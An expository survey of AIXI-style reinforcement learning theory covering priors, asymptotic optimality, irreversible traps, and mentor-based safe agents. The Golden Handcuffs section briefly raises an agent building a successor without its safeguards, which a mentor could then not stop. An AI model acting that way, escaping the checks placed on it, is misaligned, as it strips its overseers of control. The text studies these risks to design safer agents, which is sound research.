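The indifference prior makes every policy equally good for an agent with a lifetime of m steps. For an agent with two actions, Leike and Hutter build a reference machine that reads the first m bits of each program as a list of swaps. If the k-th bit is 1, the machine exchanges the two actions at step k before running the rest of the program. Each list of swaps has the same weight, so to the agent it is as if someone secretly tossed a fair coin at every step and swapped the actions on heads. The agent can't predict the next toss from anything it has learned, so its actions make no difference to the rewards it expects. AIXI's behaviour then depends only on how it breaks ties.

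Leike adds a third example, which concerns AIXItl, the bounded version of AIXI. In the form he considers, AIXItl runs a policy only if it can prove in a formal system that the policy's estimate of its own value is correct. He modifies the reference machine so that it first spends some time searching for a contradiction in arithmetic, and outputs an impossibly high value if it finds one. If arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds and the machine computes what it did before. But by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, the formal system can't prove that the search will fail, so AIXItl can't verify any policy and runs none.

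A similar construction leaves AIXI unchanged but changes the test's prior so that AIXI scores badly on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. Suppose the test puts 99% of its weight on an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while any policy that begins differently scores at least 0.99. A dogmatic prior for the test can instead bring any computable policy, even one that does nothing, arbitrarily close to the top score. Two people who use different reference machines may therefore rank the same two agents in opposite orders.

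### Whether such priors are contrived

Leike and Hutter call the machines behind the indifference and dogmatic priors unnatural. Their theorems show that bad priors exist, but give no reason to think a designer would end up with one by accident. On a machine with no special bias towards π, a program that copies a simple environment until the agent departs from π, and then gives no reward, must contain the simple environment, the policy and the penalty. If the policy and penalty add 30 bits, the program starts with about a billionth of the simple environment's weight. Another program of about the same length gives a reward of 1 forever after the same departure, so the two programs' effects on the agent's choice should roughly cancel.

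This defence assumes that we can recognise a machine without special bias, and nobody has found an agreed way to do so. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to weight universal machines using a random walk that moves from one machine to another more often if the compiler between them is shorter. Each machine's weight would be the share of time the walk spends on it in the long run, but he found that no such long-run distribution exists.

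Another possibility is to fix a reference machine and accept only machines that have short compilers to and from it. Leike and Hutter calculated upper bounds for their own constructions. The dogmatic machine needs at most 7 bits to imitate the ordinary one when ε is 0.01. In the other direction, the bound is roughly the number of bits needed to describe π, ε and the ordinary machine. If π is as simple as doing nothing, the test would have to be very strict to exclude the dogmatic prior. It would be more effective against the indifference prior, where the bound for one of the compilers is as many bits as there are steps in the agent's lifetime. For Leike's modified machine, which computes the same function as the original, the bound in one direction is zero. Somebody also still has to choose the reference machine.

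The objection that these priors are contrived is fair when the designer uses an ordinary programming language in good faith. But it doesn't restore an objective guarantee for AIXI, which Leike and Hutter conclude is a relative theory of intelligence. Finding a natural universal Turing machine would not solve the underlying problem either, because AIXI explores too little under every universal prior.

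### Orseau's theorem

An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of the class, the value of its policy from the current history onward approaches the best value attainable from that history. This definition ignores whatever the agent lost while learning. Hutter conjectured in 2004 that AIXI meets a version of this condition in all computable environments, but Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that it does not. His result applies to the mixture policy for any positive weights, as long as the class contains all computable environments.

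Leike's version of the proof uses an environment with two actions. Stay gives a reward of 1/2 at each step. Explore starts a stretch without reward, after which the agent is back where it started. An exploration that starts at step t lasts long enough to use up all but 1/t of the remaining discount weight. With a discount factor of 0.9, an exploration that starts at step 1,000 lasts 66 steps.

Suppose the mixture agent explored infinitely often in this environment. Each time it began exploring, the true value of its policy would be at most 1/t, which goes to zero. The agent learns to predict the value of its own policy, so the value it expects at these moments would also go to zero. But the environment is deterministic and predicts every percept correctly, so its weight never falls below its starting value w. Staying earns 1/2 in this environment, so the best value in the mixture is always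 at least w/2. An optimal agent can't expect less than that, so it must eventually stop exploring.

A second computable environment behaves in the same way until the agent has stopped exploring, after which Explore leads to a reward of 1 at every step. The agent sees the same history in both environments, so it keeps playing Stay, and from then on its value remains 1/2 below the best attainable. Orseau calls this the good enough effect, because the agent's present strategy is good enough that it expects further exploration to lose more reward than it gains.

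Sunehag and Hutter (2012) remark in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* that even a finite class can produce this kind of failure. The endless game of Left and Right was an example, because an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 and a weight of 0.95 on A never explored.

### Strong and weak asymptotic optimality

One might ask whether any agent at all can pass a test that AIXI fails. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, distinguish two versions of the test. Let gₜ be the gap at step t between the best value attainable from the current history and the value of the agent's policy. Then

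strong asymptotic optimality: gₜ → 0

weak asymptotic optimality: (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)/n → 0

In random environments, the convergence must hold with probability one. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop running experiments that reduce its reward, while a weakly optimal agent may run them forever as long as the share of time it spends on them goes to zero.

Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic policy is strongly optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments, if the discount function is computable. In an environment where Up gives 1/2 and Down gives 0, a strongly optimal policy must eventually stop playing Down for long stretches, because each stretch would open a gap between the policy's value and the optimal value. With a discount factor of 0.99, for instance, 29 steps contain a quarter of the remaining discount weight, so the policy must eventually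 stop playing Down 29 times in a row. A second environment is identical except that, from then on, 29 Downs in a row unlock a reward of 1 for every further Down. The policy never finds this reward. It earns at most 1/2 when about 3/4 is attainable, so the gap never falls below about 1/4.

For weak optimality, the result depends on the discount function. With geometric discounting, Lattimore and Hutter construct a policy that achieves it in this class, but the policy is not computable. No computable deterministic policy can be weakly optimal, because another program could predict its every action and reward only the opposite one. With discount factors of 1/(k(k + 1)), no deterministic policy is weakly optimal, computable or not. At step k, half of the remaining discount weight then lies in the next k steps, so a thorough exploration always takes up a fixed share of the agent's life so far,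 and the average gap can't go to zero.

This complicates what we can conclude from Hutter's theorem on ergodic Markov decision processes, where a growing horizon helped the mixture policy. In a class as large as this one, a horizon that grows in proportion to the agent's age is too long for any deterministic policy.

### Agents that explore enough

Leike shows that in general an asymptotically optimal agent has to keep exploring, and for a whole effective horizon at a time. A single unusual action isn't enough, because the reward may appear only after 29 such actions. Several agents explore enough, and their guarantees either hold for any prior that gives every environment in the class some weight or don't involve a prior.

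Lattimore and Hutter's agent is estimate-based. According to Leike and colleagues, it follows the MDL principle and explores through bursts of random actions. BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore proposed in 2013, adds exploration to the mixture policy instead. At each decision, it calculates how much it could learn about the environment over the next effective horizon. If this exceeds a threshold that slowly falls to zero, it spends the whole horizon gathering information. Otherwise, it takes one step of the mixture policy. BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal in random environments too, provided that the effective horizon grows more slowly than time.

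Posterior sampling needs no separate exploration phases. Leike and colleagues prove that its expected gap goes to zero in any countable class that contains the true environment, with no special condition on the discount function. Leike explains why by dividing the environments that the agent might draw into three groups:

- Some have an optimal policy that also does well in the true environment, so drawing one of them does no harm.
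- Some promise more reward than the true environment can give. When the agent acts on one of these, the rewards disappoint it, and the environment loses weight.
- Some promise less than the true environment can give. Acting on them may teach the agent nothing, but they lose weight when it draws an environment from the first group and earns more than they predicted.

The true environment belongs to the first group and its weight doesn't vanish, so the agent keeps drawing from that group. (The full proof takes a different route, because in a random environment a disappointing reward may just be bad luck.)

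In the example with two levers, posterior sampling would keep drawing the hell environment and pulling the left lever until it drew some other environment, which would take about a hundred draws on average. Once this led it to pull the right lever and collect a reward, the weight on hell would drop to zero. A dogmatic prior can therefore delay posterior sampling for a long time but can't stop it. If the environment allows the agent to recover from mistakes, and the discount function meets some mild conditions, posterior sampling's regret per step goes to zero.

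Posterior sampling is not strongly optimal. Leike and colleagues give an example in which the agent must take two steps off its usual path to check whether a reward has appeared. After the first step, it would do better to turn back, but it is still following the policy for the environment it drew, so it takes the second step too. At a discount factor of 0.9, the agent's expected value falls short of the optimal value by at least 0.045 infinitely often. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) lists posterior sampling as weakly optimal, but Leike and colleagues proved only that the expected gap vanishes and left open whether posterior sampling is weakly optimal.

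An optimistic agent needs no prior weights. It plans for the environment in which it could earn the most reward, among those that its observations haven't ruled out. Suppose the class is finite and its environments are deterministic. If the agent receives the reward it planned for, it earns at least as much as the true environment's best policy would, since the true environment was also a candidate. If it doesn't, it rules out the environment it chose, which can happen at most 999 times in a class of 1,000. Sunehag and Hutter prove asymptotic optimality for any finite class and for compact classes, roughly those that a finite number of environments can approximate to any accuracy. These results don't cover the class of all computable environments, which is neither finite nor compact.

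The proof that strong optimality is impossible relies on knowing exactly when the policy will stop exploring, so it does not rule out a policy that explores at random. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, describe one called Inq, short for inquisitive reinforcement learner. Inq is more likely to take an exploratory action the more it expects that action to reduce its uncertainty about the environment. If its horizon is bounded, then with probability one its value approaches the best attainable in every computable environment, including random ones. This settled a question Leike and colleagues left open in 2016.

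### AIQI: predicting returns instead of environments

Unlike all of these agents, AIQI, which Kim and Lee introduced in 2026, has no model of the environment. It uses a mixture to predict its return (the discounted reward over the next H steps) for each action it could take now. It then takes the action with the highest predicted return, without simulating the future or planning ahead. With a small fixed probability, it acts at random instead.

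A return is known only H steps later, so the mixture can't learn from the latest one right away. AIQI therefore splits the task among several predictors. Each inserts a return into the history only once every N steps, where N is large enough for all the rewards in that return to have arrived. Better predictions lead to better actions, and AIQI then predicts the returns of behaviour that includes those actions.

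Kim and Lee prove that for any ε above zero, one can set AIQI's parameters so that the gap eventually stays at or below ε with probability one. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* had noted that simple strategies, such as taking random actions at a fixed rate, worked only in much more restricted classes of environments. Their result shows that a fixed rate can be enough in general environments if one accepts a small permanent gap. Kim and Lee also add random actions to Self-AIXI, an earlier agent that learns models of both its environment and itself, and apply their proof to the modified agent.

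The guarantee requires a grain of truth, which means that the class of predictors must include one that correctly describes the returns that AIQI's own behaviour produces. This behaviour depends on the predictors. Kim and Lee can meet this condition with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that may consult it.

The guarantee also holds only in the limit. For a final gap of at most 0.1 with a discount factor of 0.9, the conditions allow one random action in a thousand and require the agent to predict the next 66 steps. The proof then requires predictions that stay accurate over any sequence of 39 further actions, including sequences that AIQI would enter only by chance. With two actions to choose from, the probability of producing a particular one of these sequences through random choices is below 1 in 10^128.

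| Agent | How it explores | What happens to the gap | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture policy | Only when it expects a gain | May stay at 1/2 forever | – |
| Lattimore and Hutter's agent | Bursts of random actions | Average gap goes to 0 | Deterministic environments, suitable discounting |
| BayesExp | Whole horizons of gathering information | Average gap goes to 0 | Horizon grows more slowly than time |
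| Posterior sampling | Acts on a randomly drawn environment | Expected gap goes to 0 | Countable class |
| Optimistic agent | Acts on the most promising environment | Goes to 0 | Finite or compact class |
| Inq | At random, more often when it expects to learn more | Goes to 0 | Bounded horizon |
| AIQI | A fixed rate of random actions | Eventually at most ε | Grain of truth |

The mixture policy, AIXI, has one advantage over AIQI, which is that its model of the environment is useful whoever collected the data. If AIQI learns from a history that another policy produced, it predicts that policy's returns rather than the best attainable ones. Kim and Lee give cases in which AIQI then stays more than ε below the optimum, although a self-optimising policy exists. AIXI would do well in these cases by Hutter's theorem, because it can use the other policy's data. When AIXI has to collect its own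 data, however, it may never collect the right data.

More exploration also lowers the average reward under the agent's own prior, sometimes by a lot. Leike's example is a bandit with 101 levers. The first lever always gives a reward of 0.99, one of the others always gives 1, and the remaining 99 give nothing. Over 100 pulls, the mixture policy keeps to the first lever and loses 1 in total compared with always pulling the best lever. Posterior sampling searches for the best lever and loses about 50. A failed experiment here wastes only one pull, but Leike and Hutter point out that BayesExp must also take actions that it expects to be extremely dangerous or to lose a great deal of reward.

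## Mistakes that cannot be undone

An agent that pulls a bad lever in a bandit loses the reward of one pull and can then choose again. In other environments, one action can lead into a trap, a situation that the agent cannot leave and in which high reward is out of reach. Hutter proved that the mixture policy is self-optimising for ergodic Markov decision processes, which contain no traps. If a class includes environments with traps, there may be no policy that keeps its regret low in every environment in the class.

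### The game with a trap

We can add a trap to the game of Left and Right by removing Look and making the wrong choice between Left and Right end all reward. In environment A, Left gives a reward of 1 per step, while a single Right gives 0 at that step and at every later step, whatever the agent does next. Environment B swaps Left and Right, and Safe still gives 0.6 in both. The agent can now see its rewards as it plays, but this doesn't help. Safe gives the same reward in A and B, and an agent that tries the wrong side can't get any more reward after it learns which environment it is in.

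If the mixture puts weight p on A, always playing Left in a game of m steps earns p · m on average, and always playing Safe earns 0.6m. Playing Safe for a while before switching to Left earns an amount in between. The mixture policy therefore always plays Left if p is above 0.6, always plays Right if p is below 0.4, and otherwise always plays Safe. With equal weights, it plays Safe forever, and its regret is 0.4 per step in both environments.

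These thresholds don't depend on the length of the game. When the agent could look, a long enough game made looking worthwhile at any weights, so a bad prior did limited damage. Here, an agent with a weight of 0.7 on A commits to Left however long the game is, and in B it loses all m units of reward.

No policy has a smaller worst-case regret than always playing Safe. To prove this, note that an agent's history is the same in A and B for as long as it plays Safe. The step at which it first plays something else, and the side it then picks, therefore have the same probabilities in both environments. Suppose this happens at step k. The agent has earned 0.6(k − 1) in either environment. It picked the right side in one of them, where it can earn at most 1 at each of the remaining m − k + 1 steps, and the wrong side in the other, where it earns nothing more. Its rewards in the two environments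 add up to at most

1.2(k − 1) + (m − k + 1), which is less than 1.2m

An agent that always plays Safe earns 1.2m in total across the two environments. A randomised policy averages over cases like these, so it can't exceed 1.2m either. The two informed policies together earn 2m, so the two regrets of any policy add up to at least 0.8m, and the larger is at least 0.4m.

No policy's regret per step can therefore go to zero in both environments. This class of two environments has no self-optimising policy, so Hutter's theorem doesn't apply. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example without a Safe action, where the agent has to choose a side at the first step. Tossing a coin is the best worst-case strategy, and its expected regret is 0.5 per step.

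### Asymptotic optimality inside a trap

Many of the agents in the previous section are asymptotically optimal in some sense. The impossibility result doesn't contradict this, because only reward that is still attainable counts towards the gap. After an agent plays Left in B, no policy can earn any more reward, so the gap is zero.

| Policy in the game with a trap | Regret per step in A | Regret per step in B | Gap from the second step on |
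|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Always Left | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Left or Right throughout, by a coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The two policies that risk the trap are asymptotically optimal, but the policy with the smallest worst-case regret is not. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that asymptotic optimality gives an agent no incentive to avoid traps, and even requires it to explore them all, because any of them might contain a hidden treasure.

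Some regret bounds have the same weakness. Kosoy explains that theorists often divide time into episodes and compare the agent in each episode with a policy that starts from the same state. By this measure, the agent has no further regret after the episode in which it enters a trap.

### Recoverability

Leike and colleagues identify a condition, recoverability, under which asymptotic optimality does imply low regret. Suppose an agent follows some policy π for t − 1 steps and then switches to the optimal policy for the true environment. The value it can expect from then on may differ from what it could expect if it had followed the optimal policy from the start. The environment is recoverable if the largest such difference, over all policies π, goes to zero as t grows. The game with a trap isn't recoverable, because in A the difference is always 1 for a policy that begins with Right.

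They prove that if the environment is recoverable and the agent's expected gap goes to zero, then its undiscounted regret per step also goes to zero, given three conditions on the discount factors. In the proof, the agent's value approaches the best attainable from its own history, and recoverability makes that nearly as good as the best attainable from the informed policy's history. The conditions on discounting then extend the result from discounted values to plain sums of reward.

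The discount factors must all be positive, because otherwise losses at some steps would not count. They must also decrease over time. If they went up and down, the agent could make its worst mistakes at the steps that count least. The effective horizon must grow more slowly than the agent's age, because otherwise exploration could keep taking up a fixed share of its lifetime.

Geometric discounting meets all three conditions but makes recoverability hard to satisfy. For example, a machine may need ten unrewarded steps to restart after a bad action. With a discount factor of 0.99, those steps always carry 9.6% of the remaining weight. With the factors that Leike and colleagues suggest instead, e^(−√t)/√t, they carry 4.9% at step 10,000 and 0.5% at step 1,000,000. When the horizon grows, even partially observable processes are recoverable if they have finitely many states and the agent can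 always return to the ones that matter.

The theorem covers posterior sampling, but its converse is false. In a bandit with one lever that always gives a reward of 1 and another that always gives 0, an agent could pull the bad lever only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It would lose only 20 units of reward in a million steps, but with geometric discounting the gap between its value and the optimal value would not converge to zero.

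An agent that knows the true environment and maximises discounted reward can still have high regret if the environment is not recoverable. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 per step for ten steps and nothing afterwards, while another gives 0.6 per step forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first ten steps carry 65% of the total weight, so the agent prefers the first action (0.65 against 0.6). From the eleventh step on, it gets 0.6 less per step than the other action would have given.

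### Why thorough exploration is fatal

An agent might hope to meet traps only rarely and survive by luck. Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter argue in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that thorough exploration rules this out in the long run. Their argument has three premises:

- The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments, so its gap goes to zero with probability one in each of them.
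- The true environment contains no heaven, meaning that the agent's value never approaches the maximum of 1.
- Destruction stays within reach. Some situation that a program could recognise keeps recurring, and from there a computable course of action lasting a fixed number of steps would destroy the agent with at least some fixed probability.

Suppose an agent can press a red button whenever a warning light is on, but stops after nine presses even though the light keeps coming on. A second environment behaves exactly like the true one until the tenth press, then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent's history is the same in both environments, so its behaviour is too. By the second premise, its value stays below 1, although it could reach a value of 1 with one more press each time the light comes on. Its gap in the second environment therefore doesn't go to zero. The second environment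 is computable, so this contradicts the first premise.

The agent must therefore press the button a tenth time. The same reasoning applies to every later press, so the agent presses it infinitely often. By induction on the number of steps, this also holds for longer courses of action. Cohen, Catt and Hutter call this result the "Try Everything" lemma.

The third premise completes the argument. If each press destroys the agent with probability one in a thousand, the agent survives 1,000 presses with probability 37%, 10,000 presses with probability 0.005%, and infinitely many with probability zero. So with probability one, either the agent is destroyed or destruction stops being accessible to it. The paper calls an agent in the second case incapacitated, because a person or an autopilot that could no longer destroy itself would have lost most of its other abilities too.

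A second theorem extends this to weakly optimal agents, for situations that keep occurring in a positive share of all steps. The argument would also apply to AIQI, because it acts at random at a fixed rate and so repeatedly performs every finite sequence of actions.

"Incapacitated" is sometimes too strong a word. If an agent keeps improving its armour so that the risk from each press falls towards zero, destruction becomes inaccessible in the formal sense, because its probability doesn't stay above any fixed positive level. Yet the agent has lost none of its abilities. The theorem also puts no limit on when the disaster happens, so it could come long after the agent has stopped being useful.

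The argument does not apply to the mixture policy, because that policy may stop exploring for good. The previous section treated this as a defect, but Cohen, Catt and Hutter call it reasonable behaviour here. Whether the policy is safe still depends on its prior. In the game with a trap, it is safe when the prior weight on A is 0.5 and unsafe when the weight is 0.7.

### What a helper can add

If an agent can't find out by itself which actions are fatal, it needs another source of information, such as a mentor who already knows how to avoid disaster and can take over for a step. The agent must also know when to ask for help. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that, in general, any algorithm either asks its mentor constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent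 could learn when there is no danger, both the regret and the rate of asking can go to zero as the time horizon grows.

In this model, the payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the goal is to maximise the product of these payoffs. This requires a much stricter standard than low regret per round. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses the same model and requires the total regret over all T rounds to go to zero as T grows. For example, suppose a perfect mentor never causes a catastrophe, and the agent causes one with probability 0.01 in each of 10,000 rounds. The agent's regret per round is small, but its chance of surviving to the end is about 2 in 10⁴⁴. For a 99% chance of survival, its risk per round would have to be about one in a million.

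### Kosoy's advisor

Kosoy proves a regret bound, measured from the first step, for an agent that may delegate actions to an advisor. The agent considers finitely many hypotheses, each describing a finite-state Markov decision process and the advisor's policy in it. The advisor may perform poorly overall, but in every state it must avoid actions that destroy long-run value and take an optimal action with probability greater than some fixed ε.

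The agent uses posterior sampling, but before each action it checks whether any remaining hypothesis gives the advisor zero probability of taking that action. If one does, the agent delegates to the advisor. It also discards any hypothesis whose weight falls below a small threshold.

In the game with a trap, suppose the advisor plays Safe 99% of the time and the side that earns 1 the other 1% of the time. Left is unsafe under B and Right is unsafe under A, so the agent delegates until the advisor first plays a side. This takes 100 steps on average, during which the agent earns about 40 less than the informed policy would. The agent then knows which environment it is in and earns 1 at every step. In a game of 10,000 steps, the lowest possible worst-case regret without an advisor is 4,000. Delegating at every step would be almost as bad, with a regret of 0.396 per step, or 3,960 in total, because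 this advisor rarely plays the side that earns 1.

Kosoy proves that, for a discount factor γ, the regret as a share of the maximum value is at most of order (1 − γ)^(1/4), and the number of delegations is of order (1 − γ)^(−1/4) with high probability. For an effective horizon of about 100 million steps, these expressions come to 0.01 and 100, but they leave out constants that can be very large. With 100 hypotheses, the regret bound includes a factor of 1,000, so it is useless until the horizon reaches about a trillion steps. The agent must also fix its parameters in advance to suit the discount factor.

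### Pessimism with a mentor

Finite lists of small Markov decision processes leave out most real environments. For general environments, Cohen, Catt and Hutter propose Mentee, an agent that follows the mixture policy but lets a mentor do its exploring. It defers to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more from watching. If the true environment and the mentor's policy both belong to the classes the agent considers, and the effective horizon is bounded, then with probability one the chance of deferring goes to zero and Mentee's value is, in the limit, at least the mentor's.

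In an experiment, Mentee acted on a 10 × 10 grid where each tile had a 20% chance of being a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee scored higher than Inq, BayesExp, posterior sampling and the mentor itself, while deferring to the mentor in about 7% of steps. The other learning agents explored until they fell into traps.

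But Mentee can still enter a trap when it isn't exploring. If its mentor always plays Safe and Mentee gives A a weight of 0.7, Mentee will play Left as soon as it stops deferring. In B, Left leads to a trap where Mentee can earn no more reward. The guarantee of mentor-level reward still holds there, because it compares Mentee with the mentor from Mentee's current history, and the mentor couldn't earn anything in the trap either. The guarantee therefore doesn't show that Mentee avoids traps, and a separate proof of safety is needed.

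*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that plans for the worst case. At each step, the agent adds environments to a set in order of current weight, starting with the highest, until the set holds more than a share β of the total weight. It then follows the policy whose lowest value across this set is highest. With β = 0.95, the agent in the game with a trap plays Safe until its weight on one environment exceeds 0.95, whereas the mixture policy gambles once that weight exceeds 0.6. At a weight of 0.9, playing Safe gives the agent an expected reward of 0.6 per step, while gambling would give 0.9. With β = 0.65 and a weight of 0.7 on A, the set contains only A, and the agent gambles as an estimate-based policy would.

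A pessimistic agent rarely tries anything new, so it too depends on a mentor. It samples an environment and a model of the mentor according to its current weights. It defers to the mentor if the mentor's value in that environment exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that if the true rewards never fall below some positive level, the agent's value is at least the mentor's in the limit, and the probability of deferring goes to zero.

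The safety theorem concerns any event E that a program can detect within given limits on time and memory. Consider a variant of the true environment in which all reward stops once E has happened. As long as E hasn't happened, the variant predicts exactly what the true environment predicts, so the evidence can't rule it out. If β is high enough, the variant probably stays in the agent's set for good. Causing E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or defers. The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause E is at most

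(1 − β) / (prior weight of the variant)

If the variant's prior weight is one in a million, keeping this probability below 1% requires β to be at least 1 − 10⁻⁸. This works in nearly the same way as the hell in the dogmatic prior, but here it keeps the agent from doing anything unprecedented.

The mentor only has to be someone who wouldn't cause the catastrophe, and nobody has to recognise it or describe it to the agent. This is a weaker requirement than having an overseer veto dangerous plans, because people avoid many complicated disasters only because they would never think of the steps that lead to them.

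The agent can still do better than its mentor at familiar things. In an example by Cohen and Hutter, the choice is between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives 1/2, and the mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin. Whatever β is, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run. However, Cohen and Hutter do not prove how quickly the agent reaches the mentor's level, and their method is intractable except with very simple classes of environments.

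### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, get a similar effect from an ordinary mixture policy by widening the range of rewards it considers possible. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's universal mixture also allows a reward of −L, where L is a large number. The agent learns from experience that familiar situations give high rewards, so it could gain little by leaving them and might lose a great deal.

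The universal mixture contains programs that copy any environment until some simple event occurs and then give −L forever. If these programs hold a share δ of the weight at the moment the event occurs, the agent's expected value is at most

1 − (L + 1) · δ

If the share is one in a million, an L of two million lowers the expected value to −1. The agent yields to a mentor whenever its expected value is −1 or lower, so its own policy never chooses an action that would take that value below −1.

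Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's own policy never triggers an event before a mentor does if L is at least a constant times 2^K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that detects the event. This safety guarantee holds with certainty and, unlike Cohen and Hutter's, doesn't depend on the complexity of the true environment. The larger L is, the more times mentors must have triggered an event before the agent's own policy can. If L is 1,000 times the minimum for an event, mentors must have triggered it at least 36 times.

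At step t, the agent also hands control to a randomly chosen mentor with probability t^(−1/3), to learn from the mentors. The mentor keeps control for a number of steps that grows slowly with t. Over the first T steps, the agent then does at least about as well as the best mentor at all but a number of steps of order slightly above T^(2/3). *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* presents this as an improvement on Cohen and Hutter's agent, which has only one mentor and no such bound.

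The share of time under mentors goes to zero, but slowly. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, these random handovers take up about 70% of steps around step one million, and still about 4% around step one trillion. The low-value trigger adds, in expectation, at most L/(1 − γ) times ln(1/w) steps, where w is the weight of the true environment. With L at two million and a true environment of 1,000 bits, this bound is about 140 billion steps. The bound is proportional to L, so a designer who wants protection against more complicated events must accept a weaker guarantee about how often the mentors step in.

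The mentors must be safe in whatever situation the agent or another mentor leaves them in. They also limit what the agent can achieve, because it treats good and bad novelties alike. In the game with a trap, "someone plays Left" is a simple event that has never happened. If L is large and every mentor always plays Safe, the agent also plays Safe forever. It then matches its mentors but has a regret of 0.4 per step against the informed policy. Kosoy's conditions exclude such an advisor, so Kosoy's agent can approach the informed policy's reward.

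Ebtekar and Cohen's agent is incomputable, and they say experiments are needed to find out whether a practical version can balance safety against performance. They also do not resolve the danger that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs. A mentor who then took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

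## When the true environment is not in the class

Most of the guarantees so far, with or without a mentor, assume the realizable case, in which the agent's class contains the true environment. In the non-realizable case, every environment in the class is at least slightly wrong. The agent can still update its weights by Bayes' rule and plan, but most of the proofs no longer apply.

### Forecasting when every model is wrong

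The log(1/w) bound survives, because its proof assumes nothing about where the sequence comes from. As Ryabko notes, a mixture over any countable class therefore has an average regret that goes to zero against each member, whatever generates the data. (Regret here means extra log loss.)

How well the mixture predicts depends on the best member of the class. Suppose a coin is fair, and a forecaster mixes two equally weighted models that give heads a probability of 0.4 and 0.8. On average, the 0.4 model loses 0.029 bits more per flip than the true model would, and the 0.8 model loses 0.32 bits more. The mixture soon puts nearly all its weight on the 0.4 model, and more data push that weight closer to 1 even though the model is wrong. After 1,000 flips, the mixture has lost about 29 bits more than a forecaster who knew the coin was fair, plus at most one bit for starting with two models. The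 bound on total squared error required a true member, and it fails here because the error stays at about 0.02 per flip, so the total keeps growing.

*On the Relation between Realizable and Nonrealizable Cases of the Sequence Prediction* (Ryabko, 2010) separates two goals for a forecaster when the true source may be outside the class. The easier goal is to predict well whenever some member of the class does, even if that member doesn't match the source exactly. If any predictor can achieve this for a class, a mixture over countably many of its members can too. The harder, "fully agnostic" goal is to achieve, for any source, an average loss that in the limit is no greater than that of the member that predicts that source best.

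For the class of all processes with finite memory, a mixture achieves the harder goal. It needs to include only the processes with rational parameters, because these come close enough to all the others on every sequence. No predictor can achieve the goal for the class of all stationary processes, whose statistics don't change over time. For every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s, this class contains a process that prints the sequence from the beginning but, at each step, has a one-third chance of printing a marker and starting again. If the data are exactly that sequence, the process gives each symbol a probability of 2/3 and loses about 0.585 bits per symbol. But every predictor loses at least 1 bit per symbol on some sequence, because each symbol can be chosen so that the predictor gives it a probability of at most 1/2.

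### Ryabko's linear-regret theorem

Ryabko conjectured in 2010 that mixtures can fail at the agnostic goal even when another predictor achieves it, and proved this in *Things Bayes can't do* (Ryabko, 2016). For some classes, there is a predictor whose average regret vanishes on every source, but for each mixture over the class there is a source on which its regret grows linearly. The mixture's average regret on that source exceeds a positive constant, which is the same for all mixtures.

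His construction uses sequences of 0s and 1s in which the share of 1s approaches a fixed number, say 0.11. The class contains one model for each such sequence. As long as the data match its sequence, the model assigns probability 0.11 to a 1 and 0.89 to a 0. Once the data depart from that sequence, the model predicts with certainty that every further symbol will be a 2.

Suppose the data are one of these sequences, x. The model for x is the best member of the class, and it loses about 0.5 bits per symbol. A forecaster that ignores the class and always assigns probability 0.11 to a 1 has the same loss. Ryabko's successful predictor averages this forecaster with two others that handle different sources, so its total loss on x is at most 1.6 bits more than this forecaster's.

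A mixture over the class does much worse. After each symbol, the models whose sequences had a different symbol there begin to predict a 2. They still have weight, so the mixture gives some probability to a 2, which never occurs. Averaged over the possible sequences, this adds another 0.5 bits of loss per symbol. After 1,000 symbols, the best member has lost 500 bits and the mixture about 1,000, as much as a forecaster would lose by assigning one half to each of 0 and 1.

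No choice of prior avoids this. Such a sequence has roughly 2^(n/2) typical beginnings of length n, so no prior can give most of them a weight much above 2^(−n/2). Ryabko explains that each model already gives very little probability to the data for which it is the best model in the class, so the further penalty of a small prior weight is too large. He argues that the same holds for MDL and for any other way of combining these models' forecasts.

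The theorem is consistent with the log(1/w) bound because a mixture can give positive weight to only countably many members. Here, each of uncountably many sequences has a different best member, so for most of them the best member has no positive weight and the bound doesn't apply. The theorem is also consistent with Ryabko's result that some mixture comes within about 8 log n of any predictor, because that result is for data generated by a member of the class. In this class, data generated by a member would soon depart from that member's sequence and consist only of 2s from then on, which is easy to predict.

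Models that assign probability 1 to a 2 are artificial, but Ryabko points out that the theorem still holds, with a different constant, if one averages each model with uniform guessing.

### Enlarging the class

Ryabko advises enlarging the class until it is sure to contain the source, by treating whatever is unknown as arbitrary. In his example, one could add the sequences themselves as models. Data from any of them would then be realizable, and by the 8 log n result, some mixture over the larger class would lose only about 0.5 bits per symbol on each sequence.

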